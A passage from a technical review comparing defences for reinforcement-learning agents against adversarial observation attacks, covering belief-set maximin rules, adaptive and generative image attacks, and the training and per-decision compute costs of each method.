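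The size of the map may not fully explain the loss of almost 700 points, some of which may come from the implementation and not from caution itself. A cell-by-cell check with exact Q-values shows that an unattacked maximin agent reaches the gold from every starting cell on this grid, as long as its belief set leaves out the gold and the bomb. Excluding them is safe because the episode would have ended there, but the published belief update does not exclude them. If the table entries for the gold cell stay at zero and an agent next to the gold has that cell in its belief set, the lowest value of every action is zero, so the agent has no reason to prefer the winning move. Errors in the values of rarely chosen actions could also mislead the maximin rule without affecting the greedy one.

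In the other two environments, caution reduced the clean return little or not at all at the budgets used for the main results. The clean return was 3.7 on the continuous grid, compared with 4.1 for an ordinary DQN, and a perfect 500 on CartPole. But Venkatesh and colleagues chose the budget of 0.25 for the continuous grid after shorter trials, because that budget reduced the pessimistic network's clean return the least when the network acted greedily. In one set of those trials, with three seeds, the maximin rule's clean return was negative at every budget from 0.25 to 0.5.

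The maximin agent also did worse on CartPole when the budget was raised to 0.10, twice the main budget. An attacker that chose the most damaging of nine errors at each step cut its score to 191 points, while the greedy agent kept its 500. The test used only two seeds, but it shows that an agent with a sound belief set can still make worse decisions than one that trusts the observation.

To reduce this drawback, Venkatesh and colleagues propose a hybrid rule, which they have not tested. The agent would use the maximin rule only when its belief set is still large or when the best two actions have similar Q-values, and would otherwise act greedily. Their measurements suggest a problem with using the set's size as a trigger. On the tabular grid, the set was larger without an attack than with one, so a size threshold would make the agent cautious more often when it was not under attack.

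## Evidence from stronger attackers: when the defence's assumptions fail

The Stackelberg game assumes an attacker that responds to the agent's actual policy, so a high score against an attacker that ignores the defence is weak evidence of robustness. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (Xiong et al., 2022) tests a defence that detects abnormal observations and repairs them with a denoiser. The first attacks were designed without knowledge of the defence, while a later one tried to fool the detector, the denoiser and the policy together. Some of the agent's rewards were higher under the later attack, perhaps because pursuing several goals at once left less of the budget for each. An attacker that knows the defence is therefore not always stronger, and one failed attack of this kind does little to show that a defence is robust.

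Sun and Zheng define their ideal policy against the strongest adaptive attack, but their tests fall short of that standard. Their descriptions of the PGD and MinBest test attacks do not mention the belief model, the denoiser or the minimum over possible states, and the PGD attack in their training pseudocode targets the greedy rule. PA-AD could adapt to the full defence because its director learns from the rewards the agent earns, but Sun and Zheng do not say whether they trained it against the complete agent. They describe attackers that exploit or manipulate the agent's belief as an open problem.

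### Attackers that can see the belief set

An attacker can also plan around the agent's belief set. For example, an agent in the corridor starts in *s*₀, moves right to *s*₁, and must then choose between the step and the detour. If the attacker first shows the true position, the belief set is {*s*₀, *s*₁}, which becomes {*s*₁, *s*₂} after the move. Showing *s*₂ now achieves nothing, because the agent has ruled out *s*₃.

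If the attacker shows *s*₁ at the start instead, the belief set is {*s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂}, which becomes {*s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃}. If the attacker then shows *s*₂, the agent takes a needless detour and scores 6 points instead of 10. The first false observation did no immediate harm, but it kept *s*₃ in the set. The belief set is sound throughout, so soundness does not protect the agent from this kind of manipulation.

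In November 2026 Venkatesh and colleagues trained attackers that could make such plans on the five-by-five grid. Each belief-aware attacker received the true cell and a list of 25 zeros and ones that marked the cells the agent still considered possible. These attackers used the same network and 200,000 training steps as those that saw only the true cell. The table gives average returns over 500 seeds, with three attackers trained against each rule.

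| Q-function | Deployed rule | Attackers that see only the true cell | Attackers that also see the belief set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Greedy | −612.4 | No belief set to see |
| PB-GT | Greedy | −563.9 | No belief set to see |
| PB-GT | Maximin | −352.1 | −610.5 |
| Pessimistic | Maximin | −158.9 | −435.3 |

The pessimistic agent's lead over ordinary Q-learning shrank from 453 points to 177. With the PB-GT Q-function, the maximin rule went from well ahead of the greedy rule to slightly behind it.

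Even −435.3 probably overstates the pessimistic agent's robustness. The agent averages −687 with no attack, and every attacker could have matched that by reporting the true cell at each step. The best possible attackers would therefore have lowered the average to −687 or below. The trained attackers did not find this simple strategy, perhaps partly because each had trained against a single agent and then faced 500 others.

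The results also varied widely between attackers. Three attackers trained against ordinary Q-learning differed only in their random seeds, yet the agent's average returns against them had a standard deviation of 158 points. For the pessimistic agent facing attackers that could not see its belief set, the standard deviation was 64 points.

Some attackers did more damage to an agent they had not trained against than attackers that had trained against it. The pessimistic agent's worst result over the first nine attackers averaged −320. Adding six more lowered this to −496, although all six had trained against other combinations of Q-function and rule. A good return against one frozen attacker may only mean that the attacker is weak.

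The learned attackers on the continuous grid and CartPole had no access to the interval box, so the maximin rule's much better results in those environments have not been put to a comparable test.

### Doubling the budget on CartPole

A sound belief set can still be too wide to be useful. Venkatesh and colleagues added the maximin rule over the interval box to two ordinary CartPole networks, without retraining them, and raised the budget in steps. They attacked the pole's readings in the same two ways as in their five-network test at 0.05, with a constant error and with an error that can change at each step.

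| ε | Greedy, constant error | Greedy, changing error | Maximin, constant error | Maximin, changing error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 330 | 141 | 500 | 500 |
| 0.05 | 51 | 488 | 500 | 500 |
| 0.10 | 11 | 500 | 140 | 191 |
| 0.15 | 17 | 371 | 9 | 87 |
| 0.20 | 33 | 15 | 9 | 30 |

When the budget doubles from 0.05 to 0.10, the maximin agent's score falls from perfect to 140. A CartPole episode ends once the pole leans more than about 0.21 radians either way. At a budget of 0.10, one reading narrows the angle only to a range 0.20 radians wide, almost half of the safe range, so the agent may not know which way the pole is leaning. Earlier readings help little against a constant error, because the false readings are largely consistent with one another, as they were in the long corridor when the attacker always shifted the position the same way.

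At a budget of 0.10, the greedy agent scores 500 under the changing error but only 11 under a constant error of the same size, so it is not the safer choice. The changing-error attack looks only one step ahead, so its errors may partly cancel out. If each rule is judged by its worse result at each budget, the maximin rule is ahead up to 0.10, and neither rule is usable above that. The limit may be lower for other networks, because the five networks tested at 0.05 averaged only 429 under a constant error.

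Some of this collapse would affect any defence. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the effects of an attack build up over an episode, so an overly aggressive attack can make the task effectively unsolvable. Other defences also weaken once the attack budget is large enough. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026), one group of simulated cars trained to respect safety limits had no safety violations under attack at budgets up to 0.10. At 0.20, their safety cost rose to between 29 and 68, compared with 257 for undefended cars.

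The same paper shows that random noise is a poor substitute for an attacker. On another driving task, adversarial training cut the safety cost under random perturbations from 48 to between 0.1 and 15, but the same agents had costs of 65 to 72 under the paper's own attack.

### Images that change the meaning of the scene

All the attackers discussed so far kept the observation within ε of the true state. Sun and colleagues, who include both designers of DP-DQN, removed that limit in 2025. Their attack, SHIFT, uses a generative image model to produce realistic screens that show something false.

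The attack has two versions. In one, the attacker alters the scene, for example by removing a pedestrian from the view of a car approaching a crossing, so the car drives on. In the other, the attacker shows an imagined sequence of events in which the car seems to have already passed the crossing.

Removing a pedestrian changes a few pixels by more than the budget allows, so the image falls outside the ε-ball even if it looks almost identical to the true one. Structural similarity, where 1 means identical, averaged 0.999 for the altered scenes in Freeway and 0.746 for PGD images with a budget of 15/255.

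The table shows average scores over ten games with the attack active at every step. The first column gives the score of an ordinary DQN without an attack, for comparison.

| Environment | DQN, no attack | DP-DQN, altered scene | DP-DQN, imagined events | DMBP, altered scene | DMBP, imagined events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | −20.6 | −21 | −14.0 | −20.6 |
| Freeway | 34.1 | 21.8 | 10.6 | 22.0 | 19.2 |
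| Doom | 75.4 | −116 | −303 | −185 | −302 |
| AirSim driving | 40.3 | 18.8 | 4.8 | 20.8 | 6.2 |

Under pixel noise of 15/255, DP-DQN kept a score of about 29 in Freeway and rarely changed its action. But altered scenes changed its action on 23% of steps, and imagined events did so on 51%. It did no better under altered scenes than an agent that always moves forward, and only half as well under imagined events. DMBP uses history, but the attacker also controls the observations in that history.

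An attack can exceed the ε budget and still fail against these defences. Rotating a Pong screen by one degree changes many pixels by more than a small budget allows, but the ball and paddles keep their relative positions. DMBP still scored 14.6 under this attack, while SA-DQN fell to −18. After additional training on rotated images, DMBP scored 20 even against a three-degree rotation. Such training can teach a denoiser to reverse a known distortion, but not to restore a pedestrian from an image that contains no trace of one.

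### A trade-off between three properties

Sun and colleagues propose that attacks on images face a trade-off between changing the meaning of the scene and two other properties. An attack is aligned with history if the new screen could follow from what the agent has already observed. It is faithful to the trajectory if the recent observations stay close, in total, to the true states. Existing attacks achieve at most two of the three:

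| Attack | Changes the meaning | Aligned with history | Faithful to the trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small pixel noise | No | Yes | Yes |
| Altered scene | Yes | Not fully | Yes |
| Imagined events | Yes | Yes | No |

When a pedestrian who was visible a moment ago suddenly vanishes, the altered scene does not fully match the earlier one, and an agent could in principle notice this. In the Freeway tests, however, two detectors that compared consecutive screens missed both versions of SHIFT, although they caught every pixel attack at 15/255. A third detector, built to recognise generated images, flagged more than 95% of ordinary generated screens but under 5% of those produced by SHIFT.

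Sun and colleagues call the trade-off fundamental but have not proved it, and they leave finding an attack that better combines all three properties as an open problem. The trade-off does not hold when observations are coordinates. In the long corridor, an attacker that always reports the next cell to the right changes the meaning of each observation, keeps the sequence consistent and stays within one cell of the truth. Pessimism can still help there, because the true cell remains in the belief set.

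### The assumption that broke

The proof that a belief set always contains the true state assumes that each observation lies within ε of that state. Suppose the agent is in *s*₃ and the attacker breaks the one-cell limit by showing *s*₀. An agent with no history to contradict this considers only *s*₀ and *s*₁. The rule finds the worst case among those two states and ignores the danger in *s*₃, so the agent steps and receives −10, as it did after the wheel slip.

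DP-DQN can fail in the same way. If the attacker has removed a pedestrian, all four denoised images are likely to show an empty crossing, so taking the lowest Q-value over them adds no caution about the pedestrian.

Raising ε is not a practical solution. The corridor agent would have to allow an error of three cells to keep *s*₃ in the set when it observes *s*₀. Every observation would then be compatible with all four cells, and an agent without history would always take the detour. On a screen, a budget large enough to cover the removal of a bright object would let the attacker change every other pixel by the same amount, so an observation would rule out very little.

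A trusted observation, from a source that the attacker cannot alter, would restore a sound belief. The belief set would shrink to the single state observed, regardless of earlier false observations. For example, after a trusted observation of *s*₂ and a move to the right, the agent would know that it was in *s*₃ and that an observation of *s*₀ was false. The set would grow again until the next trusted observation if the agent were driving among pedestrians and other cars, whose movements are uncertain.

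Sun and colleagues note that even one true state can expose an imagined sequence if the agent receives it before the attack succeeds. Their tests with less frequent attacks offer indirect evidence. When they altered the scene on at most a quarter of steps and showed the true screen on the rest, DP-DQN scored 28.0 in Freeway and 64.0 in Doom. When the attacker used imagined events under the same limit, it kept showing generated screens between the harmful ones, and DP-DQN scored 7.4 and −252. But DP-DQN still lost in Pong with the altered scenes, scoring −9.2. It had no information about which screens were true, and a true observation is much more useful when the agent can identify it as trustworthy.

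### Defences proposed since

Several newer methods still assume a bounded change to the observation. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) combines training on attacked observations with two smoothness penalties, all within a small neighbourhood of each observation. Li and colleagues' 2026 certificates cover only attacks up to a stated size. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a benchmark of 17 robust learning algorithms, lists changes of meaning separately from sensor errors and attacks on observations. It warns that robustness to one kind of change may not extend to another.

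The history-dependent method of Kaplowitz and colleagues also restricts the attacker to an allowed set of observations around each true state. They describe this set as a limit on distance, but the exact belief update would work with any known set. For example, a designer could allow the attacker to show a crossing with or without its pedestrian. The agent would then have to consider a hidden pedestrian whenever the crossing looked empty, unless its history ruled one out. With the maximin rule, it would guard against the right danger, but only for the deceptions the designer had listed, and it would be more cautious when nobody was attacking.

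## Evidence from timing: the cost of training and of each decision

A pessimistic agent needs extra computation first to prepare a belief model, then to train the policy, and finally to search over possible states at every decision the trained agent makes. The first two steps are done once, but the search is repeated for as long as the agent runs.

### What each method has to compute

The greedy rule needs one forward pass per decision. The maximin rule needs one per candidate state, plus the work of generating the candidates.

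| Method | Before policy training | Extra work during training | Each decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN, WocaR | Nothing | Bounds on the Q-values; WocaR also trains a second network | One forward pass |
| ATLA, PA-ATLA | Nothing | A second learner with its own environment steps | One forward pass |
| A3B (DQN version) | Nothing | A 50-step attack on each of ten sampled states | Two forward passes |
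| Interval box | Someone writes down the dynamics | Simulated attack, box update and search | Box update, then 9 or 16 Q evaluations |
| BP-DQN | Train the particle network | Simulated attack, 30 predictions and search | 30 predictions, then 30 Q evaluations |
| DP-DQN-O | Train the diffusion model | Simulated attack, denoising and search | 10 or 30 denoising steps on four images, then four Q evaluations |
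| DP-DQN-F | Train and distil the diffusion model | The same, with fewer denoising steps | One to four denoising steps on four images, then four Q evaluations |

A graphics card can evaluate many candidates in one batch, so 30 Q evaluations take much less than 30 times as long as one. Denoising is harder to speed up this way. The four images can share a batch, but each step starts from the result of the previous one.

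At every training step, the pessimistic agents of Sun and Zheng simulate an attack with ten PGD steps, each of which needs a forward and a backward pass. DP-DQN's pseudocode also denoises three screens per training step: the attacked one, and the true ones before and after the move.

A3B does its reasoning about hidden states during training and stores the result in its second network. Its attack simulation can take 500 gradient steps per game step, but the deployed agent only compares the outputs of two networks. Belaire and colleagues report the hardware they used, but not how many hours training took.

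### Training hours in the 2024 comparison

Sun and Zheng timed their own agents and two regularised agents on a single machine with an RTX 3090 graphics card. The first three columns of figures show how many hours each stage of training took.

| Agent | Belief model | Plain DQN | Robust training | Total hours | Frames per second when deployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world: SA-DQN | – | – | 3 | 3 | 607 |
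| Grid world: WocaR | – | – | 3.5 | 3.5 | 721 |
| Grid world: BP-DQN | 0.6 | 1.5 | 7 | 9.1 | 192 |
| Pong: SA-DQN | – | – | 38 | 38 | 502 |
| Pong: WocaR | – | – | 50 | 50 | 635 |
| Pong: DP-DQN-O | 1.5 | 18 | 30 | 49.5 | 6.6 |
| Pong: DP-DQN-F | 1 | 18 | 24 | 43 | 93 |

Sun and Zheng's abstract describes the "training overhead" as comparable with that of regularisation. That is fair for Pong, where DP-DQN-O takes as long to train as WocaR and 30% longer than SA-DQN. It is not true of the grid world, where BP-DQN takes about three times as long as SA-DQN and 2.6 times as long as WocaR. They acknowledge this longer time in their appendix.

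Preparing the belief model accounts for little of the total, at most 7%. Most of the time goes into training the policy.

The totals in Pong are close partly because the agents trained for different numbers of frames. SA-DQN and WocaR each trained for six million frames. DP-DQN started from a plain DQN trained for six million frames, then had only one million frames of robust training. Plain DQN takes 3 hours per million frames, SA-DQN 6.3, WocaR 8.3, DP-DQN-F 24 and DP-DQN-O 30. Six million frames of robust training would have taken DP-DQN-O 180 hours.

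However, one DP-DQN policy can be used for several budgets. Sun and Zheng trained it at 1/255 and used the same policy in every Atari test up to 15/255, whereas SA-DQN and WocaR must be trained for a particular budget. Training SA-DQN agents for three budgets would take about 114 hours.

Much of DP-DQN's robust training may also be unnecessary in Pong. In the 2024 ablation, a plain DQN acting on one denoised image did almost as well there as the full agent, and it takes 19.5 hours to train, about half as long as SA-DQN. This simpler agent did badly in the grid world, but Sun and Zheng did not test a plain DQN there with the maximin rule over all 30 predictions, which would have shown whether the seven hours of robust training were needed.

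The deployment speeds are rough measurements. SA-DQN and WocaR use the same network structure and greedy rule, so they should be equally fast, but WocaR is 19% faster in the grid world and 26% faster in Pong. Differences of this size therefore can't be attributed to the methods.

DP-DQN-O's figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. At 6.6 frames a second, choosing actions for a million frames would take 42 hours, yet the whole robust training stage took 30 hours. The two measurements probably differ in the number of denoising steps or in how frames were counted.

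### What co-training costs

Sun and Zheng also write that their training is much less demanding than alternating training, but they did not time a co-trained agent. Co-training takes extra time, most obviously because the attacker needs its own experience of the environment. If this only doubled the 18 hours that a plain DQN needs in Pong, co-training would take 36 hours, less than DP-DQN. It would probably take longer, because learning to alter whole images is much harder than learning to play.

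Most available measurements come from simulated robots, whose observations are short lists of sensor readings. Liang and colleagues trained WocaR with PPO in 2.3 hours on Hopper, a one-legged robot, and in 8.7 hours on Ant. On the robots with fewer sensors, WocaR took less than half as long to train as the ATLA methods, so ATLA took more than 4.6 hours on Hopper.

RADIAL also took more than twice as long to train as WocaR on these robots, although it is a regularisation method with no learned attacker. Avoiding co-training therefore doesn't guarantee a short training time. WocaR's search for the worst action, which uses 50 gradient steps, took 18% of its training time.

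Nakanishi and colleagues counted environment steps instead of hours. Ordinary PPO used 5 million steps on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d and 10 million on Ant. ATLA and PA-ATLA used twice as many because they alternated between training the agent and training the attacker. WocaR used 2 million on each of the first three robots and 10 million on Ant.

Training lengths can't be safely compared across papers, even for the same method on the same robot, because some papers count steps until the score levels off and others run every method for a fixed number. Belaire and colleagues report that PA-ATLA needs 2 million frames on HalfCheetah, whereas Nakanishi and colleagues ran it for 10 million. For WocaR on Ant, its own paper gives 7.5 million steps and the later one gives 10 million.

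Training time depends heavily on the task and the learning algorithm. WocaR took 2.3 hours to train with PPO on Hopper and 50 hours with DQN on Pong. A co-trained robot's training time therefore cannot be compared directly with DP-DQN's 49.5 hours.

None of these comparisons gives training times for GRAD or PROTECTED. PROTECTED also has to adapt after deployment, but Belaire and colleagues found that it can do so in far fewer than the usual 800 episodes. After ten episodes against PA-AD, its scores on all four robots were at most 5% below its fully adapted scores, and on HalfCheetah and Hopper they were higher. Adapting for ten episodes did not help in every test. Against the simpler MAD attack on Walker2d, PROTECTED scored 3,410 after ten episodes and 3,887 without adapting.

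### Co-training without the attacker's environment steps

In June 2025 Nakanishi and colleagues introduced VALT (virtual alternative training), which trains an agent against an attacker that needs no environment steps of its own. It uses soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm for continuous actions that, unlike PPO, can learn repeatedly from stored experience.

The saving is possible because the attacker's reward is the negative of the agent's. For a fixed agent, the value of an attack is therefore the negative of the agent's expected return under that attack. The attacker can compare false observations using the Q-function the agent already learns, instead of learning its own from new episodes.

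Instead of always choosing the worst observation, VALT's attacker follows a probability distribution:

$$\nu(\tilde s\mid s)\;\propto\;p(\tilde s\mid s)\,e^{-V(s,\tilde s)/\alpha}$$

*V*(*s*, *s̃*) is the agent's expected return in true state *s* if it acts on *s̃*, including a small bonus that SAC gives for varied actions. The distribution *p* is uniform over the ε-ball. The parameter α (not a learning rate here) controls how strongly the attacker prefers damaging observations, and a smaller α makes the preference stronger. For example, if two observations lead to returns of 10 and 6, the attacker chooses the more damaging one 73% of the time with α = 4 and 98% with α = 1.

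One version, VALT-SOFT, trains a small network to produce this distribution. The other, VALT-EPS, mixes random observations from the ball with a damaging one found with two PGD steps. Running PGD at every environment step was too slow, so VALT-EPS gathers experience under random noise and uses PGD only when it updates the networks.

The table gives each agent's lowest average score across the attacks tested and, in brackets, the millions of environment steps used to train it. The co-trained SAC agent learned against a real PPO attacker.

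| Agent | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLA (PPO) | 3,504 (10) | 1,806 (10) | 2,359 (10) | 2,408 (20) |
| WocaR (PPO) | 1,566 (2) | 1,575 (2) | 3,791 (2) | −637 (10) |
| SAC, no defence | −51 (1) | 2,979 (0.5) | 337 (1.5) | −1,953 (3) |
| SAC, regularised | 2,026 (1) | 2,947 (0.5) | 5,180 (1.5) | 68 (3) |
| SAC, co-trained | 1,823 (6) | 3,198 (5.5) | 1,343 (6.5) | −354 (13) |
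| VALT-EPS | 4,647 (1) | 3,212 (0.5) | 3,442 (1.5) | 1,487 (3) |
| VALT-SOFT | 3,584 (1) | 2,986 (0.5) | 4,981 (1.5) | 2,757 (3) |

The co-trained SAC agent best shows how much training a learned attacker adds, because the agent itself trains for as long as VALT. Training the attacker took another 5 million steps on the three smaller robots and 10 million on Ant. VALT needed none of these extra steps, and at least one of its versions scored higher than the co-trained agent on every robot.

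SAC itself accounts for some of VALT's advantage over ATLA. On Hopper, SAC with no defence does almost as well as VALT, and on Walker2d the regularised SAC agent does slightly better than VALT. VALT's benefit is clearest on HalfCheetah and Ant. On Ant, however, a regularised PPO agent with memory had a higher worst score, 3,196, though it used 10 million steps.

Fewer environment steps may not reduce training hours proportionately, because SAC updates its networks after every step, while PPO gathers a large batch first. Nakanishi and colleagues do not compare training hours. Needing fewer steps matters most where experience is slow or expensive to collect, as on a physical robot. This reduction in steps has not been shown for the games in the DP-DQN tests, since VALT's experiments use sensor readings and continuous actions.

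Thorough testing takes additional time, whichever defence the agent uses. Nakanishi and colleagues made about 70 training runs against each agent, with different seeds and settings, to find the strongest PPO-based attackers.

### Milliseconds per decision

Venkatesh and colleagues timed the decision rules more precisely in November 2026. Their timer started once the agent had its observation and stopped before the environment moved, so it covered the belief update and the search but not the attack or the game.

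| Environment | States searched | Greedy rule | Maximin rule | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-by-five grid | Every cell in the belief set | 0.0080 ms | 0.0548 ms | 6.8 |
| Continuous grid | 9 points | 0.0352 ms | 0.0810 ms | 2.3 |
| CartPole | 16 points | 0.0337 ms | 1.14 ms | 34 |

Venkatesh and colleagues stress that these ratios are specific to the searches used and that a finer lattice of points would take longer. But the number of points cannot explain the whole difference between the last two rows. CartPole searches fewer than twice as many points as the continuous grid, with a network of similar size, yet the maximin rule adds about 24 times as much time. The most likely cause is the belief update, which only shifts a rectangle on the continuous grid but applies the equations of motion to whole intervals on CartPole. Faster code for that update might save more time than searching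 fewer points.

The lattice becomes impractical as the number of coordinates grows. With two points per coordinate, CartPole's four coordinates need 16 points. Hopper's 11 sensor readings would need 2,048, and HalfCheetah's 17 would need 131,072. Ant has 111, far too many for a lattice. A bound over the whole box, like CARRL's, avoids this growth but gives a looser minimum. A fixed number of learned predictions also avoids it but may miss the true state.

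### When the delay matters

Atari games run at 60 frames a second, and agents commonly choose a new action every four frames. That makes 15 decisions a second, or 67 milliseconds for each. If every frame in the 2024 speed test was one decision, the Pong agents compare as follows:

| Agent | Time per decision | Share of the 67 ms available |
|---|---|---|
| WocaR | 1.6 ms | 2% |
| SA-DQN | 2.0 ms | 3% |
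| DP-DQN-F | 10.8 ms | 16% |
| DP-DQN-O | 152 ms | 227% |

DP-DQN-O is too slow to play in real time, even on a powerful graphics card. This doesn't lower its benchmark scores, because an emulator can pause until the agent chooses an action. A physical system's state would change before the action arrived.

Distillation makes decisions 14 times faster, which is enough at this rate. But the distilled version, DP-DQN-F, scored about a point less than DP-DQN-O in Pong under PA-AD at the largest budget, and its results varied more. At 100 decisions a second, the limit is 10 milliseconds per decision, and DP-DQN-F would just miss it too. BP-DQN took 5.2 milliseconds in the grid world and would meet the limit, as would the interval box, which took 1.14 milliseconds on CartPole.

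Even without a deadline, total computation may matter. DP-DQN-O took 11.5 hours longer to train than SA-DQN, and its slower decisions add another 11.5 hours after about 277,000 moves, the number an agent makes in five hours of Pong at normal speed.

Venkatesh and colleagues' untested hybrid rule would reduce the average time per decision by using the maximin rule only when the observation seems ambiguous. In Pong, an agent that used DP-DQN-O for one decision in ten and a plain DQN for the rest would average about 17 milliseconds per decision. To save that much time, the agent would have to recognise an ambiguous screen before denoising it.

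Skipping the search saves less time when the belief depends on history, because the agent must still update the belief at every step to keep it current for the maximin rule. On CartPole, this update probably takes most of the time, so skipping the search would help little.

A lower average also doesn't help an agent that must meet a deadline on every decision. In the Pong example, one decision in ten would still take 152 milliseconds, and these delays would come when the agent was least sure of the true state.
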